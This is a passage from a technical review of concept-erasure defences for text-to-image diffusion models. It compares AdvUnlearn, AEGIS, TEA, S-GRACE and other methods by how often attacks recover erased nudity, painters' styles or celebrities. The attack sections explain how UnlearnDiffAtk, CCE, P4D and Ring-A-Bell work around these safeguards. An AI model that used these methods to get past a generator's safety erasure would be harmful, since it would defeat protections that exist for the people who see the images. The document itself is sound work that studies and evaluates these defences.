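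The default retain set and attack form have the lowest ASR of those tested, so ASR might well be somewhat higher on a fresh set of prompts. But Zhang and colleagues didn't choose the retain weight simply to minimise ASR, since a weight of 0.1 gave a lower ASR than the default.

This tuning has too small an effect to explain the encoder's advantage over the U-Net. Every variant in the table has a lower ASR than AdvUnlearn on the U-Net (64.79%). The weakest variant, with unfiltered ImageNet names, is 13 points lower, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 25. With a retain weight of 0.7, the encoder has nearly the same CLIP score as ESD on the U-Net (0.300 against 0.302) but half the ASR (36.63% against 73.24%).

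### What adversarial training adds on the encoder

The most important result missing from the main table is for a text encoder trained with the retain loss but without the inner attack. AdvUnlearn adds both to plain ESD, so the table doesn't show the separate effect of each on the encoder. The retain loss presumably accounts for the better images, and it probably makes the model easier to attack, as it did on the U-Net. How much robustness the inner attack restores is unknown.

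If the retain loss alone gave an ASR of 50% with an FID near 19, adversarial training would account for a 29-point reduction in ASR. If the retain loss alone gave 21%, the inner attack would add nothing, and one could leave out the attack steps. The published results are compatible with either outcome. The U-Net results don't show which is true, because after plain ESD, attacks succeeded on 73% of prompts when the U-Net was trained and on fewer than 4% when the encoder was.

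The experiments with different attacks provide some indirect evidence. Changing only the form of the inner attack moved the encoder's ASR between 21% and 45%, so the attack clearly affects what the encoder learns. But this doesn't show that any of the three forms is better than no attack, since a badly chosen attack could make the encoder less robust. Cutting the attack from 30 steps to one raised the ASR to 28.87%, a difference of 11 prompts, which is within sampling error.

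Other methods have been compared with and without adversarial training. In *SPEED* (2025), adding it to the paper's own erasure method lowered the score under UnlearnDiffAtk from 0.75 to 0.45. This improvement is substantial, but its size may not carry over to AdvUnlearn's encoder because SPEED's method has a different erasure objective.

Other encoder methods show that an inner attack isn't always necessary. HiRM made attacks much less successful without one. TEA doesn't use one either, yet Farashah and colleagues measured an average ASR of 1.14% for TEA and 1.38% for AdvUnlearn on three fixed sets of attack prompts. TEA also had a higher CLIP score, 0.307 against 0.292.

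SafeText comes closer to the missing configuration because it has one loss for erasing and one for retaining, and no opponent of any kind. Hu and colleagues train the encoder $\tau_s$ to solve

$$\min_{\tau_s}\; L_u-\lambda L_e.$$

$L_u$ is the average distance between the new and original embeddings of safe prompts, and $L_e$ is the same average for unsafe prompts. Training keeps the safe embeddings near their original positions and pushes the unsafe ones away from theirs, which are known to produce nudity. It does this without running the U-Net and doesn't specify where the unsafe embeddings should end up.

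Hu and colleagues generated pictures from the same prompts and random seeds before and after training, and measured the share of exposed body parts that disappeared. On four sets of unsafe prompts, SafeText removed between 98.7% and 99.4%, AdvUnlearn between 88.8% and 97.2%, and ESD on the U-Net between 79.6% and 86.7%. The SafeText result shows that an encoder can suppress nudity very thoroughly without adversarial training. But no attacker had optimised these prompts against the models, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the models resist optimised attacks.

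SafeText's training data also differ from AdvUnlearn's. Hu and colleagues used 30,000 unsafe and 30,000 safe prompts from Civitai, a website where people share prompts and images. AdvUnlearn has a single concept name to erase, and its inner attack adds variety by finding new contexts for that name. Thousands of real prompts may provide the same variety. If so, SafeText's success doesn't mean that AdvUnlearn would work without the inner attack if the rest of its training stayed the same.

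The eval-learn package should make it easy to fill this gap directly. Its warm-up setting delays the first attack, so a warm-up lasting the whole run should produce the missing encoder. That encoder would probably have a different CLIP score, so the experiment would need several retain weights to compare the two methods at equal fidelity.

### Other concepts, and a better target for the U-Net

Zhang and colleagues compared the U-Net with the text encoder only for nudity, but Li and colleagues report results for AdvUnlearn on the U-Net for two other concepts. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against the U-Net in 38% of cases for Van Gogh's style and 58% for churches, compared with 2% and 6% for the text encoders that Zhang and colleagues trained. These rates are all multiples of 2%, as they would be if each test used 50 prompts. The attack would then have succeeded on 19 prompts versus one for Van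 Gogh and 29 versus three for churches, and sampling error can't explain differences that large.

The two halves of this comparison come from different research groups, however, and the *AEGIS* results show signs of mixed data. For nudity, Li and colleagues list AdvUnlearn with the U-Net's ASR of 64.79%, but with the FID of 19.34 and CLIP score of 0.290 that Zhang and colleagues published for the encoder. That row is probably copied from the earlier paper, so the matching ASR shouldn't count as a replication. ESD's ASR under the same attack also appears as both 73.24% and 76.05%.

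Li and colleagues suspected that the U-Net performed poorly in their main experiment because of ESD's target, which reverses the original model's prediction for one word. In the original model, the noise prediction for "nudity" was close to the one for "naked" but far from those for "sexual" and "erotic". ESD training shifted the predictions for "nudity" and "naked" but barely affected those for "sexual" and "erotic", so an attacker could still use these last two words to reach the concept.

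Their remedy replaces the word in the target with an optimised embedding $c'$, which they call an adversarial erasure target. The search for it minimises

$$\|\epsilon_0(x_t|c')-\epsilon_\theta(x_t|c)\|_2^2+\|\epsilon_0(x_t|c')-\epsilon_0(x_t|c)\|_2^2.$$

This makes the original model's prediction for $c'$ resemble both the trained model's current prediction for "nudity" and the original model's prediction for that word. The ESD formula then points away from $c'$ instead of from the word. Li and colleagues intend $c'$ to lie near the centre of the group of related words, so that moving away from it affects all of them. The optimised embedding only sets the target, whereas the inner attack in AdvUnlearn changes the prompt that the trained model receives, so the two techniques can be combined.

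| Training on the U-Net | ASR with ESD's target | ASR with the optimised target |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 76.05% | 26.06% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.79% | 5.63% |

Changing the target lowered the ASR by 50 points for ESD and 59 for AdvUnlearn, both more than the 44-point reduction Zhang and colleagues got by moving from the U-Net to the encoder. The complete *AEGIS* method, which replaces the retain prompts with a penalty on changes to the U-Net's weights, had an ASR of 8.45% and an FID of 17.43, so better robustness didn't require worse images.

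A U-Net can therefore be made more robust than AdvUnlearn's encoder, at least against this attack. The encoder's clear advantage in the original comparison applies to training with ESD's target. An encoder trained with the optimised target might also improve.

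## Attack tests: how robust the trained encoders are, and what they damage

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate AdvUnlearn encoder for each of six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style and four kinds of object. They attacked every model with UnlearnDiffAtk, which used 40 rounds of optimization on each test prompt to improve the word pieces it added. They then checked the generated pictures with NudeNet for nudity, a classifier trained on paintings for style, and an ImageNet classifier for objects. They ran the same attack on models from other erasure methods, including ESD and SalUn, which retrains only the U-Net weights that matter most for the concept.

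Each cell gives the ASR, the FID and the CLIP score, in that order. The original model's values are 100%, 16.70 and 0.311.

| Concept | AdvUnlearn | SalUn | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 21.13%, 19.34, 0.290 | 11.27%, 33.62, 0.287 | 73.24%, 18.18, 0.302 |
| Van Gogh's style | 2%, 16.96, 0.308 | Not tested | 36%, 18.71, 0.304 |
| Church | 6%, 18.06, 0.305 | 62%, 17.38, 0.312 | 60%, 20.95, 0.300 |
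| Parachute | 14%, 17.78, 0.306 | 74%, 18.87, 0.311 | 58%, 21.40, 0.299 |
| Tench (a fish) | 4%, 17.26, 0.307 | 14%, 17.97, 0.313 | 48%, 18.12, 0.301 |
| Garbage truck | 8%, 17.92, 0.305 | 42%, 18.03, 0.311 | 26%, 24.81, 0.290 |

For style and objects, AdvUnlearn did better than ESD on all three measures. ScissorHands was the only other method to match AdvUnlearn's 6% attack success rate on churches, but its FID was 68.02. The differences between AdvUnlearn's results for style and objects mean little, because each test had only 50 prompts. The 2% for Van Gogh is a single successful attack, and its 95% interval reaches 10%.

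Nudity was harder to erase. Of 142 attacks, 16 succeeded against SalUn and 30 against AdvUnlearn. Zhang and colleagues prefer AdvUnlearn because it does less damage. The difference is clear in FID but very small in CLIP score (0.287 for SalUn and 0.290 for AdvUnlearn). A lower retain weight would have made AdvUnlearn nearly as robust as SalUn, but with a somewhat lower CLIP score.

### Attacks with a free token embedding

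UnlearnDiffAtk has to build its attack from existing word pieces. CCE (circumventing concept erasure), which Minh Pham and colleagues published in 2023, makes up a new one. The attacker collects several pictures of the erased concept and searches for a token embedding $v$ with which the erased model can denoise them:

$$\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t|c_v)\|_2^2\,\right].$$

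Here $x_t$ is a noisy version of one of the pictures, $\epsilon$ is the noise in it and $c_v$ is a prompt that contains $v$. This is the denoiser's ordinary training loss, except that the weights stay fixed and only $v$ changes. The attacker then inserts the learned vector into the test prompts. The attack uses one vector for the whole concept, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk starts a new search for every prompt.

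Zhang and colleagues ran CCE and two more text attacks, PEZ and PH2P, against their encoders.

| Concept | UnlearnDiffAtk | CCE | PEZ | PH2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 21.13% | 39.44% | 3.52% | 5.63% |
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Church | 6% | 36% | 2% | 4% |
| Parachute | 14% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Tench | 4% | 24% | 0% | 2% |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 44% | 4% | 6% |

PEZ and PH2P search for a text prompt that describes a given picture. PEZ measures the match by CLIP similarity and needs no access to the image model, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025). PEZ therefore can't adapt to the defence, which probably explains its low success rates.

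Zhang and colleagues attribute CCE's success to its larger search space. Suppose each token embedding were a single number, the only words had the values 0, 1 and 2, and the erased model still drew a church for values between 1.3 and 1.6. A text attack that calculated 1.4 as the best value would have to round it to 1 and would fail, whereas CCE could use 1.4 directly. Real token embeddings have 768 numbers, so the ordinary vocabulary leaves far more of the space empty.

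But CCE has this freedom at only one position, while UnlearnDiffAtk can fill several. CCE also learns from pictures of the concept, which may help it as much as the freedom does.

Like CCE, AdvUnlearn's inner attack moves a vector freely, but it takes only 30 small steps from a random start and always puts the vector in front of the concept's name. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that CCE uses far more computation to find its vector. In their nudity test, CCE succeeded against AdvUnlearn in 57.75% of cases, compared with the 39.44% that Zhang and colleagues measured. Different example pictures or detector settings could account for the gap. By either measurement, an AdvUnlearn encoder is much weaker against CCE than against text attacks.

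Only STEREO resisted CCE in that test. The attack succeeded in 5.63% of cases against STEREO, compared with 59.86% against S-GRACE (the method that Yin and colleagues propose) and 71.13% against R.A.C.E. STEREO (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) is a two-stage defence that first collects strong adversarial embeddings and then fine-tunes the model against them. It finds those embeddings with CCE, so it had already trained against this attack. *SuMa* (2025) also found that STEREO withstood CCE while R.A.C.E did not, but that STEREO reduced image quality.

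Users can't enter CCE's vector as a text prompt, but some image tools let them load learned embeddings from a file. For a service that accepts only text, the text attacks are the relevant test.

### Two later comparisons

Yin and colleagues compared AdvUnlearn with other methods that use some form of adversarial search. Only AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE train the text encoder, and most of the others train the denoiser. *R.A.C.E* (2024) changes weights in the U-Net, though it is easy to misclassify because it searches for adversarial text embeddings and builds on ESD. Receler trains add-on modules in the U-Net, CPE (Concept Pinpoint Eraser) and STEREO also train the denoiser, and RECE edits the U-Net's cross-attention weights directly.

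The table gives the ASRs for nudity in percent. "No attack" means the test prompts as users wrote them. An asterisk marks a figure that Yin and colleagues obtained by running another group's method. They copied the unstarred figures from earlier papers, except for the S-GRACE results.

| Method | Part changed | No attack | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | Average | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
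| Original model | None | 92.25* | 100.00* | 100.00* | 100.00* | 98.06 | 0.313* |
| ESD | U-Net | 14.00 | 75.00 | 26.06* | 80.00 | 48.77 | 0.301* |
| RECE | U-Net | 15.49* | 64.79 | 13.38 | 65.49 | 39.79 | 0.310 |
| R.A.C.E | U-Net | 5.00 | 49.00 | 19.72* | 47.00 | 30.18 | 0.294* |
| Receler | U-Net | 26.76* | 31.20 | 1.10 | 42.25* | 25.33 | 0.310 |
| STEREO | U-Net | 3.52* | 29.58* | 7.75* | 30.99* | 17.96 | 0.302 |
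| CPE | U-Net | 3.52* | 37.32* | 0.00 | 30.28 | 17.78 | 0.312 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 7.75* | 19.72 | 16.90* | 21.13 | 16.38 | 0.293* |
| S-GRACE | Text encoder | 2.11 | 14.79 | 5.63 | 12.68 | 8.80 | 0.294 |

The two encoder methods have the lowest averages, but AdvUnlearn leads CPE and STEREO by less than two points. AdvUnlearn was stronger against P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, and weaker against Ring-A-Bell. Its CLIP score was the lowest in the table, while CPE's was almost the same as the original model's. On these figures, CPE, a denoiser method, came close to AdvUnlearn's average robustness with much less damage.

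The copied figures make such small differences unreliable. AdvUnlearn's results for P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk come from its own paper, so they are not a second measurement. Yin and colleagues say they copied figures only when the settings were the same, and their nudity test used 142 prompts. But 47%, 49% and 80% of 142 are not whole numbers, so the figures for R.A.C.E and ESD must come from a test of another size, perhaps 100 prompts. Some results for objects don't match either. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, Yin and colleagues give AdvUnlearn an unstarred 2% on garbage trucks and 8% on tench, while Zhang and colleagues had reported 8% and 4%.

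For Van Gogh's style, all the adversarial methods except RECE averaged below 6%, so the choice of component made little difference. The methods differed more on objects. For churches, the average was 2% for S-GRACE, 3% for Receler, 5% for AdvUnlearn and 18.5% for R.A.C.E. For parachutes, it was 1% for S-GRACE, 12.5% for AdvUnlearn and about 18% for the other three.

Concepts without a clear name or shape were much harder to erase. Yin and colleagues also tried to erase violence and illegal activity, though they did not test AdvUnlearn on either. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, S-GRACE produced violent images in 37.62% of cases and images of illegal activity in 73.47%. R.A.C.E did worse, with 68% and 80%. Yin and colleagues also generated images from the adversarial embeddings that S-GRACE had found for these concepts during training. Most of the images did not show the concept, so the inner attack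 had given the encoder poor examples of what to suppress.

In August 2026, Farashah and colleagues published a second set of comparisons with their own method, TEA. It includes two more methods that train the text encoder: Safe-CLIP, which fine-tunes CLIP on a large dataset to remove unsafe concepts, and DES, which distorts the embeddings of sexual prompts using a large stored codebook. It also includes GLoCE, which instead adds small gated modules to the denoiser. The test used ready-made attack prompts, and the ASRs are again percentages for nudity.

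| Method | Part changed | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Average | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 93.20 | 98.13 | 86.40 | 92.58 | 0.315 |
| Safe-CLIP | Text encoder | 52.10 | 65.42 | 50.37 | 55.96 | 0.311 |
| ESD | U-Net | 45.60 | 26.17 | 26.10 | 32.62 | 0.306 |
| SalUn | U-Net | 3.20 | 3.74 | 5.15 | 4.03 | 0.288 |
| GLoCE | U-Net | 3.80 | 0.00 | 5.51 | 3.10 | 0.302 |
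| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 2.10 | 0.93 | 1.10 | 1.38 | 0.292 |
| DES | Text encoder | 1.50 | 0.93 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 0.305 |
| TEA | Text encoder | 1.20 | 0.00 | 2.21 | 1.14 | 0.307 |

The order of the last three methods is not meaningful. The percentages are consistent with sets of 1,000, 107 and 272 prompts. If those were the sizes, AdvUnlearn failed on 25 of 1,379 prompts, DES on 19 and TEA on 18. TEA had the best average even though it failed on six P4D prompts and AdvUnlearn on only three. The CLIP scores are a better reason to prefer TEA or DES.

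As with ESD, AdvUnlearn resisted ready-made prompts much better than a direct attack. P4D succeeded in 19.72% of cases when Zhang and colleagues ran it directly, compared with 1.10% with ready-made prompts here. Farashah and colleagues also ran UnlearnDiffAtk, MMA and Ring-A-Bell with full access to each model, and TEA had the lowest ASR under all three.

Training TEA on Stable Diffusion 3.5 lowered the average ASR from 42.79% to 7.49% and the CLIP score from 0.323 to 0.311. DES lowered the average ASR only to 24.86%, and its ASR under the Ring-A-Bell attack was 32.91%, compared with 37.97% for the original model. An encoder method that works on Stable Diffusion 1.4 may therefore need more than retraining to work on a newer model. The test did not include AdvUnlearn.

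### Why Ring-A-Bell gives both 16.90% and 0.93%

Ring-A-Bell succeeded against AdvUnlearn on 16.90% of prompts in one comparison (24 of 142, with a 95% interval of 12% to 24%) and 0.93% in the other (probably 1 of 107, with a 95% interval of 0.2% to 5%). The intervals don't overlap, so chance can't explain the difference.

Yin and colleagues counted a picture as nude if NudeNet reported any body part with a confidence of at least 0.45, while Farashah and colleagues required 0.6 for this attack. A picture that NudeNet scores at 0.5 therefore counts as a successful attack only in the first test. Such borderline pictures might be common with AdvUnlearn if it often generates people in scanty clothing instead of nudes. Farashah and colleagues found that NudeNet flagged clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs in pictures from another model, FLUX.

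The prompts differed too. Ring-A-Bell first estimates a direction for the concept in the text encoder's output, then uses a genetic algorithm to find words whose embedding points in that direction. An attacker must choose how strongly to push along it and how long the prompt should be. Yin and colleagues used a strength of 3 and a length of 16 tokens.

However, a stricter detector or milder prompts would be expected to affect ESD as well as AdvUnlearn. If the second test were simply easier, ESD's rate should have fallen too, but it was almost the same in both comparisons (26.06% and 26.17%). The two differences may have cancelled out for ESD, or the groups may have used different AdvUnlearn encoders.

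ESD's results elsewhere show how much the test set-up can matter. Lee and colleagues also used 16-token prompts and a threshold of 0.45, but Ring-A-Bell succeeded against their ESD model in 78.95% of cases. The threshold can't explain that gap, but the prompts or the choice between ESD-x and ESD-u could. Scoring one set of AdvUnlearn images at both 0.45 and 0.6 would at least isolate the effect of the detector's threshold.

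### Encoder methods do not win as a class

Training the text encoder doesn't make a model robust without a suitable training objective. Farashah and colleagues conclude from their tests that methods which erase concepts in the text encoder are more robust. But in their own table, Safe-CLIP, which trains the encoder, has an average ASR of 55.96%, far higher than ESD, SalUn and GLoCE, which all change the denoiser.

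AEGIS, by contrast, trains the U-Net against an optimised erasure target. Li and colleagues compared it with other denoiser methods on erasing nudity.

| Method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receler | 65.49% | 64.79% | 20.42% | 17.26 | 0.297 |
| STEREO | 45.77% | 14.08% | 7.04% | 18.27 | 0.286 |
| SalUn | 19.86% | 11.27% | 7.04% | 33.62 | 0.287 |
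| AEGIS | 12.06% | 8.45% | 3.52% | 17.43 | 0.303 |

AEGIS also did better than the AdvUnlearn encoder in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, on both attacks and both measures of quality. The difference is about 13 points under UnlearnDiffAtk (95% interval 5 to 21) and 8 points under P4D, though the P4D difference is within sampling error. Chance could explain the difference between AEGIS and S-GRACE (12.68%) under UnlearnDiffAtk. The best results for the two components are therefore similar on this attack, although AEGIS has the higher CLIP score.

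The same method can score very differently in two papers, which makes it hard to rank all these methods in one list. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against STEREO in 14.08% of cases according to Li and colleagues and 30.99% according to Yin and colleagues. For Receler, the figures are 64.79% and 42.25%. STEREO was harder to attack than Receler in both papers, but by 51 percentage points in the first and 11 in the second. The two papers differ by 17 points on STEREO and 23 on Receler, much more than the 4 points between AEGIS and S-GRACE. The figures for AEGIS also come only from the group that developed it.

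Lee and colleagues tested denoiser and encoder methods under the same set-up. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded less often against two denoiser methods, SalUn (9.80% of cases) and EraseDiff (18.31%), than against two versions of HiRM, an encoder method (19.01% and 22.54%). EraseDiff's CLIP score was 0.307, within 0.008 of the original model's, but in tests by Zhang and colleagues it had scored only 0.180. How damaging a method appears can evidently depend on who trained it and with what settings.

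Encoder methods had a clearer advantage in erasing people. Farashah and colleagues erased ten celebrities at once and ran UnlearnDiffAtk with full access to each model. The attack recovered an erased person in 4% of 50 images for TEA, 6% for AdvUnlearn and DES, 38% for GLoCE, 76% for UCE (which edits cross-attention weights) and 92% for ESD. Farashah and colleagues did not test AEGIS, STEREO or CPE, the denoiser methods that did best on nudity.

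The controlled experiments showed that the text encoder is the better component to train when ESD's loss and the adversarial training are kept the same. This advantage does not extend to every method. Denoiser methods with other objectives now do as well on nudity, and STEREO, the one strong defence against CCE, trains the denoiser.

### Damage to other images

AdvUnlearn's nudity encoder lowered the CLIP score on harmless captions by 0.021 in tests by Zhang and colleagues, 0.020 in those by Yin and colleagues and 0.023 in those by Farashah and colleagues. In Farashah and colleagues' tests, TEA lowered it by only 0.007 and DES by 0.010. AdvUnlearn's encoders for style and objects lowered it by between 0.003 and 0.006. These figures are averages over thousands of captions, so we can't tell from them whether the damage falls mainly on pictures of people, where a nudity encoder seems most likely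 to do harm.

FID is less useful for comparing the groups. Farashah and colleagues report 14.37 for AdvUnlearn and 13.96 for TEA, both lower than the 16.70 that Zhang and colleagues measured for the unaltered model. Farashah and colleagues' table has no FID for the original model, so their scores probably measure how much each erased model's images differ from the original model's, rather than from real photographs.

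Zhang and colleagues also show that an encoder can drop an object and keep the rest of the prompt. With garbage trucks erased, "garbage truck in a parking lot" gave a parking lot. With tench erased, "baby tench in a pond" gave a human baby in a pond, so "baby" still affected the image but no longer described a fish.

#### Other painters

Farashah and colleagues tested how erasing one painter affects others, whose styles AdvUnlearn's retain set does not directly protect. They generated pictures from the same prompts before and after erasure, some naming the erased artist and some naming others. They compared the pictures using LPIPS, a neural-network-based measure of how different two pictures look, where zero means no difference.

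| Method | Van Gogh erased: his prompts | Van Gogh erased: other artists | McKernan erased: her prompts | McKernan erased: other artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| TEA | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| GLoCE | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

A good eraser has a high LPIPS for the erased artist and a low one for other artists. When AdvUnlearn erased Kelly McKernan, a contemporary painter, pictures in other artists' styles changed three quarters as much as pictures in hers. GLoCE left other artists almost untouched, though it also changed the Van Gogh pictures much less than AdvUnlearn did. LPIPS also rises when a picture keeps its style but changes its composition, so these figures don't prove that other styles disappeared. They still reveal side effects that are hard to detect with everyday captions, on which the Van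 Gogh encoder that Zhang and colleagues trained had a CLIP score only 0.003 below the original's.

#### Lost celebrities and missing faces

Farashah and colleagues used an automatic celebrity detector to check whether erasing one person affects others. They erased one, five or ten people, then used each model to generate pictures of 100 celebrities who should have remained. The detector recognised 89.8% of these celebrities in the original model's pictures. With TEA, it recognised 89.7% after one person was erased and 82.6% after ten. AdvUnlearn and DES kept fewer than TEA in all three cases. This is unsurprising for AdvUnlearn, whose standard retain prompts name kinds of object but no individual people.

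When a prompt names an erased celebrity, the model should draw someone else. After AdvUnlearn had erased Melania Trump, the detector found a face in only 70.8% of 250 pictures. The other 73 counted as successful erasures because they had no face to recognise, so AdvUnlearn's apparent success at removing the identity came partly from not drawing a visible face.

Encoder training doesn't always cause this problem. TEA drew faces in at least 96.8% of pictures whether it erased one, five or ten people, while DES fell to 75.2% with ten. ESD, which trains the U-Net, drew faces in only 66.0% to 73.6%. AdvUnlearn's share rose to 82.8% with five people erased, but these were different people, so the increase doesn't mean that erasing more people is safer.

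An encoder trained to erase nudity can also make celebrities harder to recognise. Lee and colleagues combined a HiRM encoder of this kind with a U-Net from which SPEED, a denoiser method, had erased 50 celebrities. With SPEED alone, a classifier recognised 88.48% of the celebrities who were not meant to be erased. Adding the HiRM encoder reduced this to 79.30%, although its training did not involve celebrities. The encoder's CLIP score on COCO captions fell only from 0.315 to 0.306, so it is a poor indicator of this loss.

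## Transplant tests: putting the trained encoder into other image models

A developer who wants to erase nudity from ten image models could train each one separately, or train one text encoder and copy it into all ten. Zhang and colleagues considered this reuse the most important practical reason for training the encoder. To test it, researchers take an encoder trained with one model, put it into another without further training, and attack the combined model.

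### When a transplant is possible

The new encoder must have the same architecture as the one it replaces and produce vectors of the length the denoiser accepts. Stable Diffusion 1.x takes 768 numbers per position, so it can't use the larger CLIP encoder from version 2.1, which produces longer vectors.

The encoder's vectors must have the right shape, and they must also be similar to the ones the denoiser learned from. Suppose one encoder represents "dog" as (1, 0) and "cat" as (0, 1), while another encoder of the same design does the opposite. A denoiser trained with the first would draw a cat when the second encodes "dog". Developers usually avoid this problem without trying to, because they start from the same published encoders. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 both learned from the original CLIP encoder's vectors.

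Erasure training changes some of those vectors, and its effect on another denoiser depends partly on the loss. AdvUnlearn's loss compares noise predictions from Stable Diffusion 1.4's U-Net. If a change in an embedding doesn't affect that U-Net's predictions, it doesn't affect the loss, but it might still affect a different denoiser's output. TEA's loss depends only on the encoder's output vectors, so it isn't tied to one denoiser in this way.

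TEA's risk bound also applies to a transplant, provided that both risks and the threshold classifiers are defined for the new denoiser. That denoiser may be more sensitive than the old one to any remaining difference between concept and safe embeddings. It may also generate nudity from safe prompts more often, which would weaken the bound even if the embeddings matched perfectly.

Newer models use several text encoders:

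| Model | Text encoders |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | CLIP-L |
| SDXL | CLIP-L and CLIP-bigG |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP-L, CLIP-bigG and T5-XXL |
| FLUX.1-dev | CLIP-L and T5-XXL |

All of these models include CLIP-L, so an encoder trained for Stable Diffusion 1.4 can be swapped into each, but they may use it differently. In FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, CLIP-L supplies a single pooled vector that summarises the prompt, while T5 supplies a sequence of vectors, one per position. Replacing only CLIP-L therefore leaves the detailed description of the picture, which comes from T5, unchanged.

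### AdvUnlearn's encoder in three related models

Zhang and colleagues moved their nudity encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4 into version 1.5 and two customised models, DreamShaper and Protogen. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) under UnlearnDiffAtk before and after each transplant. In version 1.5, the ASR dropped from 95.74% to 16.20%, a relative fall of 83%.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Relative fall | FID | CLIP score |
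|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 (no transplant) | 100% | 21.13% | 79% | 16.70 to 19.34 | 0.311 to 0.290 |
| SD 1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 83% | 16.86 to 19.27 | 0.311 to 0.289 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 32% | 23.01 to 27.40 | 0.312 to 0.295 |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 48% | 20.63 to 24.47 | 0.314 to 0.298 |

The encoder worked as well in version 1.5 as in version 1.4, the model it was trained with. If the test had 142 prompts, the attack succeeded on 23 in version 1.5 and 30 in version 1.4, a difference within sampling error. However, this was an easy transplant because the two versions are closely related.

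The results for the customised models were much worse. The attack still succeeded on about 87 of 142 prompts in DreamShaper (95% interval 53% to 69%) and 61 in Protogen. The transplant made both models safer, but not robust.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar each model is to version 1.4. They don't say whether the makers of DreamShaper and Protogen fine-tuned the text encoder, the denoiser or both, so the cause is unclear. If a model's encoder was fine-tuned, the transplant would remove it, and the denoiser would receive vectors it had not been trained on. If only the denoiser was fine-tuned, it would receive vectors like those it was trained on but might turn them into different pictures.

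The quality scores are weak evidence that the problem lies in the denoiser. A badly matched encoder should make images fit their prompts less well, but the CLIP score fell by only 0.017 in DreamShaper and 0.016 in Protogen, less than the 0.021 in version 1.4. However, FID rose more in the customised models, by about 4 points compared with 2.6 in version 1.4. A general tendency to draw nudity does not easily explain DreamShaper's high ASR after the transplant, since its ASR before the transplant was lower than version 1.4's.

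A control experiment could separate the two explanations by first replacing DreamShaper's encoder with the original CLIP encoder from version 1.4, then replacing that with the AdvUnlearn encoder. Any change after the first swap would come from losing DreamShaper's own encoder, and any further change after the second would come from the erasure training.

### S-GRACE transferred better to the customised models

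Yin and colleagues moved their S-GRACE encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4 into the same three models and used the same attack.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Relative fall | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 (no transplant) | 100% | 12.68% | 87% | 14.05 to 15.01 | 0.313 to 0.294 |
| SD 1.5 | 95.74% | 22.70% | 76% | 13.90 to 12.27 | 0.314 to 0.308 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 43.97% | 51% | 21.50 to 20.06 | 0.318 to 0.308 |
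| Protogen | 83.10% | 23.24% | 72% | 18.55 to 16.39 | 0.319 to 0.312 |

The ASRs before the transplant match those in the AdvUnlearn test to two decimals, so they were probably copied from it. After the transplant, S-GRACE's ASR was 17 points lower than AdvUnlearn's in DreamShaper (95% interval 6 to 29) and 20 points lower in Protogen (9 to 30). The two methods did not differ clearly in version 1.5. DreamShaper was the hardest of the three models to protect with either encoder, which suggests that the difficulty is partly due to DreamShaper itself.

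Yin and colleagues link S-GRACE's transferability to its erasure loss, which compares text embeddings without passing gradients through the denoiser. This explanation fits the concern that AdvUnlearn's encoder may be tailored to one U-Net. But the two methods differ in other ways, including how they find adversarial embeddings, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the loss.

The S-GRACE figures are also odd, because versions 1.4 and 1.5 should respond to the same encoder in much the same way, as they did with AdvUnlearn. Instead, the CLIP score fell by 0.019 in version 1.4 and by only 0.006 in version 1.5, where the ASR was 10 points higher. This may be because the transplant test used a more lightly trained encoder than the main experiment. If so, part of the rise in ASR comes from the lighter training, and S-GRACE's losses in transfer are smaller than they appear in the table.

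### HiRM's CLIP encoder in FLUX

FLUX is a harder test because its denoiser is a transformer and most of the information about the prompt comes from T5. Lee and colleagues left T5 unchanged and replaced only the CLIP encoder in FLUX.1-dev with one trained by HiRM-R, which steers the concept's vectors towards random targets. They compared this with a transplant of Diff-QuickFix's edited encoder and with four methods applied to FLUX itself. The four include concept ablation (CA), which fine-tunes the denoiser to treat the concept as something more general, and EraseAnything, which was designed for FLUX.

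The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced nudity. The Ring-A-Bell prompts are the short version, with 16 tokens.

| Method | How it was applied | Ring-A-Bell | MMA | I2P | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | None | 88.42 | 25.40 | 4.49 | 0.308 |
| HiRM-R | Transplant | 37.89 | 9.70 | 3.23 | 0.308 |
| Diff-QuickFix | Transplant | 57.89 | 12.20 | 4.44 | 0.306 |
| UCE | To FLUX itself | 65.26 | 9.30 | 3.27 | 0.309 |
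| ESD | To FLUX itself | 41.05 | 7.10 | 2.93 | 0.307 |
| EraseAnything | To FLUX itself | 29.47 | 6.60 | 2.64 | 0.305 |
| CA | To FLUX itself | 11.58 | 3.20 | 1.83 | 0.302 |

HiRM's encoder lowered the success rate of short Ring-A-Bell prompts by 57% without reducing the CLIP score. This is a large effect for a change to one pooled vector, and close to what ESD achieved by fine-tuning FLUX. Longer prompts of 38 and 77 tokens succeeded 38.95% and 44.21% of the time after the transplant.

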